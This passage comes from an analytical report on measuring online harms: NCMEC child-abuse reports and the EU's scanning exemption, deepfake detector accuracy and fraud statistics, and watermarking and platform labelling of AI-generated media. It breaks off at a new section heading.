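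About 77% of the reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC passes these on to foreign police forces. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports in 2024. Its staff judged 106,353 of them, or 52%, to be relevant under German criminal law, according to the *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The share was also about half in 2023, with 89,336 relevant reports (Bundestag, 2025).

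A report can be correct about what an image shows and still not describe a crime in Germany. Critics often call the other half false reports, which may be true of some. Sweden similarly told the Commission that not all the reports it receives describe crimes under Swedish law. Google's 0.54% and the BKA's 48% are compatible because Google's reviewers and German police use different criteria to assess different sets of reports.

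According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president said that the agency forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times and that 75% of leads identify a suspect. He expected this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to keep records of who used which IP address for three months. The number of forwarded cases is about 8% of the number of reports, but the share of useful reports could be higher because several reports about one user can end up in one case.

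Later stages are much harder to follow. These are the figures that four countries gave the European Commission for 2024.

| Country | Reports | Children identified | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 205,728 | 19,344 | No data |
| Sweden | 23,834 | 118 | 14 |
| Austria | 18,276 | 6 | 334 |
| Denmark | 10,918 | 105 | 44 |

Germany's count of children includes victims of abuse unconnected to the internet. Austria counted only children whom police identified through NCMEC reports, six in total, or about one for every 3,000 reports. Sweden's 14 convictions all relate to NCMEC reports, but the figure includes only final judgments. Denmark's count of 44 convictions will rise as courts decide pending cases.

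The Austrian ratio looks poor partly because hash matching finds images that analysts have already seen, and police may have identified the children in them years ago. Romania told the Commission that it had identified no Romanian victims, which it attributed to most of the material already being known internationally. A match can still lead to a new victim if the person who shared the old image is also abusing a child and police find evidence of this when they search that person's home or devices. Detection is least reliable for new images and grooming conversations, which are more likely to involve a child in danger now.

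### Why reports don't count abuse

The number of reports is roughly a product:

reports = acts of sharing × share scanned × share recognised × reports per recognised act

Only the first factor is a harm. If sharing rose by 20% while the proportion that companies scanned fell by half, reports would fall by 40%.

Many reported files are duplicates. In 2025 companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos, but only 13.9 million of the images and 7.3 million of the videos were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Each copy may hurt the person in it, but counting copies would overstate the number of children abused.

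Laws also change the number of reports. Reports of online enticement, which includes grooming and sexual blackmail, rose by 158% in 2025, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, had just made both kinds of report compulsory. NCMEC credits the law with giving a more realistic picture of trafficking. Some of the increase may reflect a real rise in these crimes, but nobody can tell how much from the reports.

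AI-related reports grew even faster, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Over 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had detected possible abuse images in data for training AI models. Amazon's reports contained nothing that police could use to find an offender or a victim. About 182,000 reports, an eighth of the 2025 total, involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

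More reports don't necessarily produce more investigations. In Denmark, reports rose by 44% between 2022 and 2024, while the number of cases police opened fell by 15%. Sweden had an unusually high number of police reports in 2023 because officers worked through a backlog that went back to 2018.

### When Messenger went dark

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company's servers can't compare its images with a list of known abuse images. Meta began turning on this encryption by default in Messenger in December 2023. Because of the timing, services where scanning became harder can be compared with services where it mostly continued, although other things also changed in 2024.

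NCMEC's reports about the EU, by type of service, are in the Commission's evaluation:

| Type of service | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, messaging or e-mail | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 |
| Social media or online gaming | 325,800 | 351,700 | 393,500 |

Reports from chat services fell by 59% in 2024, while those from social media and gaming rose by 12%. The number of CSAM items that Meta found among EU users fell by about 58%, from 3.6 million to 1.5 million. NCMEC attributes part of the worldwide fall in reports to encryption. The split between services supports this, because reports from social media would probably have fallen too if people had shared less. However, in 2024 NCMEC also began letting companies bundle reports about the same viral image, which lowers the count even if scanning doesn't change.

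So encryption very likely reduced coverage by a lot. How much this harmed children is much less clear. If most of the missing reports were about viral copies of old images, police may have lost few useful leads. If they included new images from people who were abusing children at the time, the loss could be grave. The number of identified children did not fall along with the reports. The countries with data for both years identified 2,666 children in 2023 and 3,111 in 2024, excluding Germany, whose figures include offline abuse, and Malta, which changed its source. This is weak evidence that encryption did no damage, because investigations take months or years and several countries don't separate online from offline cases.

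Some offenders may also have moved to Messenger because encryption had made it safer for them, and nobody outside the chats can count how many did.

### The lapse of April 2026

EU privacy law forbids companies to monitor messages without users' consent. In 2021 the EU introduced a temporary exemption that let them voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228, with 92 abstentions, against extending it (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and the exemption expired on 3 April.

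*Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported in late June that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, compared with an average of about 560 in 2024. The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in leads, and the BDK, a German detectives' union, had argued that the decisive leads come from private channels, which companies would no longer be allowed to search. Neither prediction came true in the first months. The BKA said that numbers had always fluctuated and that it could not yet establish a concrete link between the slight fall and the end of the exemption.

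This episode can't show whether scanning is useful, because most scanning continued after the law changed. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue, relying on other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. The German totals don't show whether smaller companies stopped. Meister concludes that the exemption is unnecessary. The largest companies did manage without it for about three months, though a court might disagree with their legal reasoning.

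The EU restored the permission on 23 July, this time with an exemption for encrypted messaging, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). It now runs until 2028 while negotiations on a permanent law continue, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Since 2022, the Commission has wanted that law to include mandatory detection orders. The member states' governments left them out of their 2025 position, as eucrim explains.

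### Is scanning worth it?

The Commission has evaluated the temporary rules twice. Its first report, in December 2023, found large gaps in the data from companies and governments, and the second found that the gaps persisted. The Commission could not calculate how many children police had identified because of companies' reports, or establish a clear link between reports and convictions. It called the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the benefits justified the intrusion into private messages.

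It nevertheless concluded that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate" and that voluntary reporting appeared to contribute significantly to protecting children. It cited thousands of identified children and millions of images and videos removed from circulation. The number of identified children is weaker evidence than it seems, because Germany accounts for 86% of the 22,473 children in the 2024 total, and its figure would include children identified without voluntary reporting, such as a child whose teacher called the police.

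Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, attacks this reasoning in *Chat control evaluation report*, calling it "legally and ethically reckless" to make the rules permanent when the Commission can't link scanning to convictions. He is right that a lack of evidence against a measure is a poor reason to keep it, particularly one that involves searching the messages of people who aren't suspected of anything. But the missing data don't show that scanning fails either. His complaint about significant error rates also applies much better to grooming detection than to matching known images.

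Child Helpline International's *Legal Uncertainty on CSAM Detection* argues that the exemption let platforms remove millions of images, which helps victims heal and prevents further abuse. The claim that removal helps victims is the more plausible of the two on current evidence. When images of someone's abuse are still being shared, fewer strangers will see each copy that a platform blocks, whether or not police make an arrest. Hash matching is well suited to blocking known copies. NCMEC also sent platforms over 172,000 notices about specific material in 2025, and the images or videos came down after 2.6 days on average. But nobody has measured how often a blocked image reappears on another service, so the net reduction in viewing is unknown.

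Showing that scanning prevents further abuse would require evidence on how much abuse takes place. Police in Germany recorded 17,126 cases of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 16,354 the year before, according to UBSKM's *Zahlen und Fakten Sexualisierte Gewalt gg. Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026). These figures count abuse rather than uploads, but they exclude unreported cases, and they rise when more victims come forward or when scanning leads police to more offenders. A successful detection programme could therefore increase the recorded number for years.

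It should be possible to count the children police find because of a platform's report. Austria already records how many children are identified through such reports, and Estonia and Sweden record how many convictions result from them. If other countries did the same, and also recorded whether each report came from hash matching, a classifier or a user, researchers could compare what each contributes.

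## Deepfake detectors and fraud

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI, often to imitate a real person. Detecting deepfakes is harder than hash matching, which finds abuse images that analysts have already seen, because nearly every fake a detector processes is new. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) describes the best-known deepfake fraud. In 2024 a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup authorised a transfer of $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake.

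Detectors have scored close to 100% on standard benchmarks for years. They do much worse on deepfakes that people have circulated, and many frauds take place where no detector is running.

### Traces of particular generators

Many image generators build a picture by enlarging a smaller internal version, which leaves faint, regular patterns in the pixels that detectors can use. A face swap can leave a seam where the new face meets the old head. Video detectors can also use odd changes between frames, and voice detectors use frequency patterns in short slices of sound.

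Developers mostly train a detector on real and fake examples rather than writing rules for these traces, and the detector learns whatever separates the two groups. If all the fakes come from five generators, it can get a near-perfect score by learning the traces of those five, and training doesn't require it to learn anything that would expose fakes from a sixth.

In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested the detector sold by their company, BitMind, on images from 21 generators. Its AUC was at least 0.999 for 18 of them but 0.856 for one called Hourglass. Hourglass produces pixels directly, without the decoding step that most recent generators use, and Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector partly relies on traces of that step. However, the detector caught some other generators that lack the step. The product combines four networks, and one of them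 had an AUC of 0.211 on an older set of face swaps, which means it rated the real face as more suspicious than the fake in almost four out of five real-fake pairs. Two of the other networks scored 0.95 on the same set.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

The most widely cited field test is Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of material that circulated in 2024. The non-profit TrueMedia.org and its partners collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from people who submitted suspicious files to a detection site. The material comes from 88 websites and is in 52 languages.

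Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested nine open-source detectors on its dataset, three each for video, audio and images, and compared the results with the detectors' scores on the datasets in their original publications. AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These relative drops understate the loss, because an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A detector that falls from 1.0 to 0.5 loses half its AUC but all of its ability to tell real from fake.

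| Medium | Open-source AUC, original tests | Open-source AUC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |

(The three video detectors in the table fell by about 41% on average, so the 50% may include other models. The audio and image figures match.)

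The commercial results come from 22 models by seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024. None of the companies had seen the test data. The table shows only the best model for each medium, and contracts prevented the team from naming it, so a buyer can't tell which product did well. No commercial model reached 90% accuracy, the team's low-end estimate of human forensic analysts' accuracy. The audio result may be too high because of weaknesses in how the team labelled the recordings. The commercial tools were clearly better than the free ones, but *VendorBench-100* (2026), a later benchmark of image detectors, notes that the accuracy figures in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are markedly lower than vendors' marketing claims.

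Much of the problem was unfamiliar data. When the team retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best AUC rose to 0.82 for video and 0.92 for audio, but only to 0.73 for images. The retrained detectors were still vulnerable to changes a fraudster can make in a minute. Background music cut the accuracy of the audio detectors by 18% and made them miss many more fakes, and text on an image cut accuracy by 9%.

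### Detectors in 2026

The April 2026 version of BitMind's detector reaches an AUC of 0.915 on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and 0.822 on the videos. That is level with the best commercial image detector of 2024 and slightly better than the best video detector. Miyachi and Uys, who were testing their own product, also report its recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is 58% for images and 24% for videos. A platform that can tolerate wrongly flagging only one in a hundred real videos would therefore miss about three quarters of the fake ones.

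The fakes in that test were also about two years old. Miyachi and Uys checked their detector on newer fakes, made more than two months after its training ended, and it flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. This is encouraging, but the collection had no real images or videos, so the test could not measure the false positive rate.

Tests by people who weren't selling the detector are mostly worse:

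- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, collected clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, with the subtitles, stickers and beauty filters left in. Detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard laboratory set fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes.
- *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports on twenty detectors and ten generators from the last four years. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 76% over that period. Small deliberate changes to the images, designed to fool the detectors, pushed every one of them below 2%.
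- *DF26* (2026) covers videos of people speaking in public, made with seven recent generation set-ups. Several leading detectors were close to guessing. Human viewers also spotted these fakes less often than older ones.

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) likewise found that fewer than half of the detectors tested had an AUC above 0.60 on modern face swaps. Sumsub, the identity-verification company that hosts the paper's code and data, has an interest in showing that free detectors fail, but the independent results are similar.

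Retraining improved BitMind's video detector on media from recent generators, raising its AUC from 0.864 in the November 2025 version to 0.936 in the April 2026 version. The later version had trained on output from some of the same generators, so the gain shows how quickly a company can catch up with a new generator but is little evidence of how well its detector would do on the next one. A year-old score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works today.

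### Setting the threshold in advance

Most studies of voice detectors report an equal error rate. The evaluator adjusts the threshold until the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. If both are 10%, the equal error rate is 10%. The evaluator needs to know which test recordings are fake to find this threshold, but a bank has to choose its threshold before the first call comes in.

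Suppose a deepfake detector scores genuine recordings around 6 in the laboratory and fakes around 2, so a threshold of 4 separates them. If a phone line lowers every score by 3, genuine callers score around 3 and fakes around −1. An evaluator who knows which calls are fake would move the threshold to 1 and report the same equal error rate as before. A bank still using 4 would flag almost every genuine caller.

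In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach measured how much the choice of threshold matters. They tested five voice detectors, trained on the laboratory dataset ASVspoof5, on recordings of celebrities from social media. For each detector, they compared thresholds fixed in advance with the ideal threshold, which gave equal rates of false positives and false negatives on those recordings. The best detector's F1 fell from 91% at the ideal threshold to 65% at the default threshold of 50% probability.

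That comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop. The published F1 scores at the ideal threshold appear to cover only genuine recordings, while the other scores are averages of the F1 for genuine recordings and the F1 for fakes. In the first column below, the ideal-threshold scores are recalculated as the same kind of average, using the published equal error rates. The table omits the fifth detector, RawNet3, because it did worse than guessing.

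| Detector | Ideal threshold, set with the answers | Threshold carried over from ASVspoof5 | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST with Wav2Vec2 | 89% | 78% | 65% |
| Nes2Net | 86% | 85% | 65% |
| Whisper-based | 76% | 69% | 46% |
| AASIST | 73% | 49% | 67% |

The main finding holds, but the size of the loss varies a lot between detectors. Nes2Net loses almost nothing with the carried-over threshold, while AASIST drops to 49%. AASIST's ideal thresholds on the two datasets were far apart, at 1.94 and 5.61, which cannot be inferred from the equal error rates.

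On SocialDF, a newer collection of mostly Instagram clips, the choice of threshold matters less because the detectors barely separate real from fake. The lowest equal error rate was 38%, while guessing would give 50%. When Schäfer and Steinebach used whole recordings and the default threshold, the three detectors they tried labelled every clip genuine.

Image detectors can wrongly flag many more real photos when their thresholds are set on recent AI images instead of older ones. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors on about 9,000 real smartphone photos. Several wrongly flagged at most 11% of the photos with thresholds set on images from older generators, but between 17% and 91% when the thresholds were set in the same way on recent AI images. UnivFD's rate rose from 0.2% to 39%.

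The detectors' poor performance on the recent images partly explains these false alarms. None of the twelve had an AUC above 0.624, and a detector that is close to guessing has an equal error rate close to 50%, so a threshold set at that point will flag a large share of real photos. This would explain a false-alarm rate of about 39%, but not 91%. When von Stryk and Keuper set a stricter threshold that limited false alarms to 5%, even the best detector caught only 13.5% of the recent fakes. Most of the phone photos came from models sold before 2018, so the results are weak evidence about the newest phones, which process pictures much more heavily.

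Averaging AUC over several test sets can also hide a threshold problem. A detector might give real videos 0.1 and fakes 0.3 on one dataset, and real videos 0.6 and fakes 0.8 on another. Its AUC is a perfect 1 on each, but no single threshold works for both. On the combined data the AUC is 0.75, because the fakes from the first dataset score below the real videos from the second. Platforms receive videos from mixed sources, and Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) found on seven benchmarks in *When AUC Misleads* that the average AUC consistently overstates performance on such mixtures.

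### What the fraud figures count

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026).

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business e-mail compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
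| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's $893 million figure covers every complaint that refers to AI, whether or not it involved a deepfake. That includes scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages and nobody faked a face or voice, and it could include fake investment schemes that merely advertised AI trading. But victims who never realised that a voice was cloned won't mention AI, and the FBI thinks many investment victims don't know AI was used. The true figure for deepfake fraud could therefore be well above or below $893 million.

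The report's nearest measure of voice cloning is its figure for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025. Arup, a single company, lost five times that in one transfer.

Raza cites the FBI's annual reports as evidence that losses are "in the billions" and that complaints have grown more than tenfold. The 2025 report doesn't support either claim. Its total for AI-related losses is under $1 billion, and its comparison tables for older victims have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024 because the FBI didn't yet record them. Losses from government impersonation nearly doubled from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025, but less than 1% of the 2025 losses came from complaints that mention AI.

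The FBI's loss figures also can't show whether detectors help, because the FBI doesn't break them down by whether the victim's bank, employer or phone company used one. Estimating the effect on harm would require comparing losses at similar banks with and without a detector, or before and after banks introduced one at different times. Vendors' accuracy figures can't replace that comparison, and neither can their estimates of the fraud they have stopped, which depend on their own guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

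### No detector on the line

Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice usually has no detector on their phone, so the call goes unchecked however good detectors are elsewhere. A detector at a bank's call centre can catch someone impersonating a customer to the bank, but not a scammer who poses as a customer's grandson and persuades her to send the money herself.

Little research on deepfakes addresses live detection. Raza classified 389 papers, published from 2017 to 2025, on detecting particular kinds of deepfake. Of these, 71% dealt with faked video of public figures. Another 28.5% dealt with audio, nearly always recordings that the detector could analyse in full afterwards. Raza found no papers on live detection, and none of 13 widely used benchmarks tested it. This is partly because the search used keywords and picked up few papers from security conferences. Mittal, Hegde and Memon,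 for example, proposed a method for live video calls in 2023. But live detection probably is understudied, and *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) says the same of live audio. It adds that the main audio benchmarks contain no fakes from the speech generators released in 2024 and 2025.

On phone calls, compression and lost data also distort the traces that detectors rely on, and a warning has to arrive before the victim agrees to pay. False alarms would be a bigger obstacle. If one call in 100,000 came from a cloned voice (an invented figure), a detector with a 1% false positive rate would give about 1,000 false warnings for every correct one.

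Coverage could be much better for investment fraud, the largest category in the FBI's AI figures. Criminals often advertise these schemes on social media with fake videos of celebrities or executives, and a platform can scan the videos before anyone sees them. Watermarks could also help if the criminals used a generator that adds them. But most of the persuading happens later in text chats, where a deepfake detector has nothing to analyse.

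### Stopping the payment

A bank can stop a fraudulent payment without knowing whether the voice behind it was real. An FBI team asks banks to freeze money after a victim reports a transfer. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. For victims aged 60 and over, banks froze 50%.

This is a better outcome measure than any detector score because it is measured in money, but it doesn't estimate the effect on fraud as a whole. The team depends on victims who report quickly and give full transaction details, so its cases are probably easier than average. Freezing money also doesn't guarantee that the victim gets it back. The frozen amount equals about 3% of all losses reported that year. Responding faster to more cases might raise that share considerably, since in one case $449,000 was still in the criminals' account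 when the team asked for a freeze.

Checking a payment through a second channel, often by calling back on a known number, should work against a cloned voice for the same reason. The FBI describes a case where a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank already had a warning about the account, so it asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. The instructions turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money. But this is one case, chosen for a report on successes, and the FBI gives no success rate for call-backs or payment delays.

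The FBI also warns people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. In 2025 it reached 3,780 victims, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed, and it estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. That is about $60,000 each, which is plausible for a fraud that often takes people's retirement savings. But the estimate depends on how much more they would have sent without a call from the FBI, and some would have stopped anyway because they became suspicious or ran out of money.

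## Watermarks and labels on AI-generated media

The generator adds a watermark or provenance metadata when it produces an image, so these marks don't depend on the traces that deepfake detectors look for. In Google's own tests, its detector found the watermark in well over 99% of edited images. But a mark only changes what people believe if somebody reads it and tells them, and social media platforms have left a large share of marked images unlabelled.

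### How an image carries its origin

Google launched its watermark, SynthID, in 2023. After a generator has finished a picture, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to see. A second network, the decoder, scores a picture for these changes without needing the original picture or the prompt. The watermark can also carry a short code, which lets Google use it differently for different generators and customers. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot.

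C2PA is a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A generator that follows it attaches metadata to the file about which tool made or edited the picture, and the company signs this metadata cryptographically. Anyone can check the signature to see who issued the metadata and whether someone has tampered with it. The metadata gives a viewer more information than a watermark does, but it is easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can all remove or break it. Once the metadata is gone, a viewer can't tell from the picture that it ever had any.

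OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to its images since 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID, so that a signal remains when the metadata is gone. That month Google said more than 100 billion images and videos had its watermark, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon. But the count of marked items doesn't show how many of them anyone ever checked, or what share of deceptive images has a mark.

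### What the robustness test measured

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to other companies. They watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common edits, such as colour changes, added noise and compression. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images.

| Strength of the edits | Recall, SynthID | Recall, best competing watermark |
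|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Most severe, several edits combined | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Google was testing its own product, but its lead over competitors is large, and later cases in which the watermark survived reposting support the result. The test covered everyday edits, though, not attempts to defeat the watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) points out that researchers have removed other watermarks and have also forged them on genuine work.

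A large platform that labelled images automatically would need a stricter threshold, because a false positive rate of 0.1% would mislabel a million of every billion unmarked images.

### One picture from generator to viewer

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether four platforms labeled AI-generated pictures and videos in September 2026. They asked ten AI tools to generate a hyperrealistic person walking down the street. The picture from ChatGPT came with C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. They uploaded it from an empty account and checked for a label 24 hours later. Instagram and X had added one, but TikTok hadn't, although its published policy lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses.

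The team then downloaded its posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own signals. If another user saves such a picture and posts it on a second platform, that platform will find nothing unless it checks for the watermark.

Even when a platform adds a label, people may not see it. In the researchers' larger sample of posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. For the rest, a viewer had to open the post's description. For a label to reduce harm, a viewer who notices it must also understand it, and either believe the picture less or decide not to share it. An audit of platforms can't measure those steps.

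### Why platforms miss marks

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran the first large audit of this kind. In October 2025 it reported that five platforms had correctly labelled 169 of its 516 AI-generated posts, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. In March 2026 Indicator ran another test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table compares that audit with the upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

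| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

Platforms seem to be getting better at labelling AI-generated media, and Instagram may have improved a great deal. The size of the change is uncertain because the September test used a different mix of generators and only 17 files. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal.

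Many of the failures occur because generators label their media in different metadata formats and platforms don't read all of them. The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, explains that Meta's generator writes its AI tag into ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI put theirs into C2PA metadata, in different versions of the standard. In March, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised content from Meta and OpenAI but not from Google. Both probably scored 67% because each missed one generator out of three. To fix this, the platforms would have to read all of these formats, which they already know how to do, rather than build a better watermark detector.

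### Fakes in real feeds

Uploads by auditors are an easy case, because auditors don't try to hide where their pictures came from. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and some terms about AI. They examined 500 of these posts by hand. Among the 400 from searches on risky topics, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. Across all the deepfakes in the sample with a known view count, the median was 160,000 views.

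The sample included only 43 deepfakes, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 20% to 48% for the true share among posts found this way. The researchers also counted a post as fake only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms may have labelled some of those, since five posts the researchers hadn't identified as AI-made carried a label.

The share is lower than the 61% in the upload test, perhaps because many deepfakes in circulation never had a mark or had lost it. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026), a study of AI image generators, found that 38% watermarked their output adequately and 18% adequately labelled deepfakes. These figures count each generator once, however popular it is. The share of all AI images with a mark could be much higher, since Google and OpenAI both mark theirs. But harm reduction depends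 on how many harmful images are marked, and someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark.

### Checking an image by hand

Anyone who doubts an image can also check it themselves. Until October 2026, most people had to ask Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check for Google's watermark, which introduced additional errors.

In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored photograph of an activist, Nekima Levy Armstrong, in tears during her arrest. Reporters asked Gemini three times whether the image had a SynthID watermark. According to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026), Gemini first answered that Google's AI had probably altered the image, then that the photograph was authentic, and finally that the image was not made with Google's AI. Google couldn't reproduce the first result or explain the discrepancy. In July, Lead Stories (2026),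 a fact-checking site, found that Gemini gave wrong answers when someone checked two files in the same chat. For example, after checking an image without a watermark, it missed the watermark in a video. Lead Stories suspects that the chatbot caused the errors, not the detector behind it. If so, Google's 99.98% may be accurate for the detector but a poor guide to the answers people received.

On 7 October Google opened a separate website where anyone can check a file. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) notes that it recognises only content from Google and its partners. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as AI-generated or AI-edited. The people who posted the images said they were neither. Google then updated the detector. Five images are too few to estimate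 a false positive rate, but a wrong answer about a politician's photograph can do much more damage than one about a trivial image.

Other companies' tools did no better. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies. They found six and fooled five of them.

### Labels and belief

People may not check a watermark even when they can. Full Fact's *Fake pictures of Katie Hopkins in hospital shared online* describes three fake images of the British media personality, all with a SynthID watermark. Many commenters still seemed to think the images were real. A visible label might have helped them, and experiments give some idea of how much.

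*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For a random half, the page ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also made people less interested in learning more about the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on their support for it or on their general worry about misinformation.

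So a label can make people trust an article slightly less without changing what they think about its subject. This is only indirect evidence about deepfakes, because the article wasn't a fake and many readers may already have had a view on basic income. A label might have more effect on a shocking video of an unfamiliar event. But the people in the experiment had agreed to read the labeled article, and users scrolling through a feed pay less attention.

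*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews several other experiments that tested labels on misleading posts. In one, Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only disclosed AI use hardly affected whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with them. The warnings were better suited to discouraging sharing. This limits the usefulness of watermarks, which can only support labels that disclose AI use.

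Labels also affect content they aren't meant to affect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended, but also made people more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other research in which labels increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. People may reasonably assume that a platform that labels AI images has labelled all of them.

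This side effect matters more when platforms miss most fakes. Suppose 100 people see each of the 43 deepfakes from the September study. A label stops 20 of them from believing a fake, and a missing label leads 10 more people to believe one (both numbers are invented). The 14 labels then prevent 280 false beliefs, while the 29 missing labels create 290. If the platforms had labelled 26 of the 43, about the same share as in the upload test, they would have prevented 520 and created 170. Partial labelling could therefore do slight harm even if complete labelling would do a lot of good. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say whether platforms' current labelling does more harm than good.

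Germani and Spitale argue that AI labels are the wrong tool for disinformation, because plenty of AI-made content is true and plenty of disinformation is human-made. They think watermarks would be better used to find bot networks and other bulk sources of automated content. They seem right about what a watermark can establish. But a photorealistic picture of an event that never happened is a special case, because a viewer who learns that it is AI-made knows most of what they need to know.

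The effects on belief and sharing described above come from people's answers in studies, not from their behaviour in their own feeds. A platform could measure that behaviour by showing labels to a random half of its users and comparing what the two halves share. The comparison would have to include unlabelled posts to detect the labels' side effects. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that some research suggests labelled posts get less engagement. That could reduce the spread of fakes, but it also gives creators a reason not to disclose AI use, and creators add about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok.

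### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

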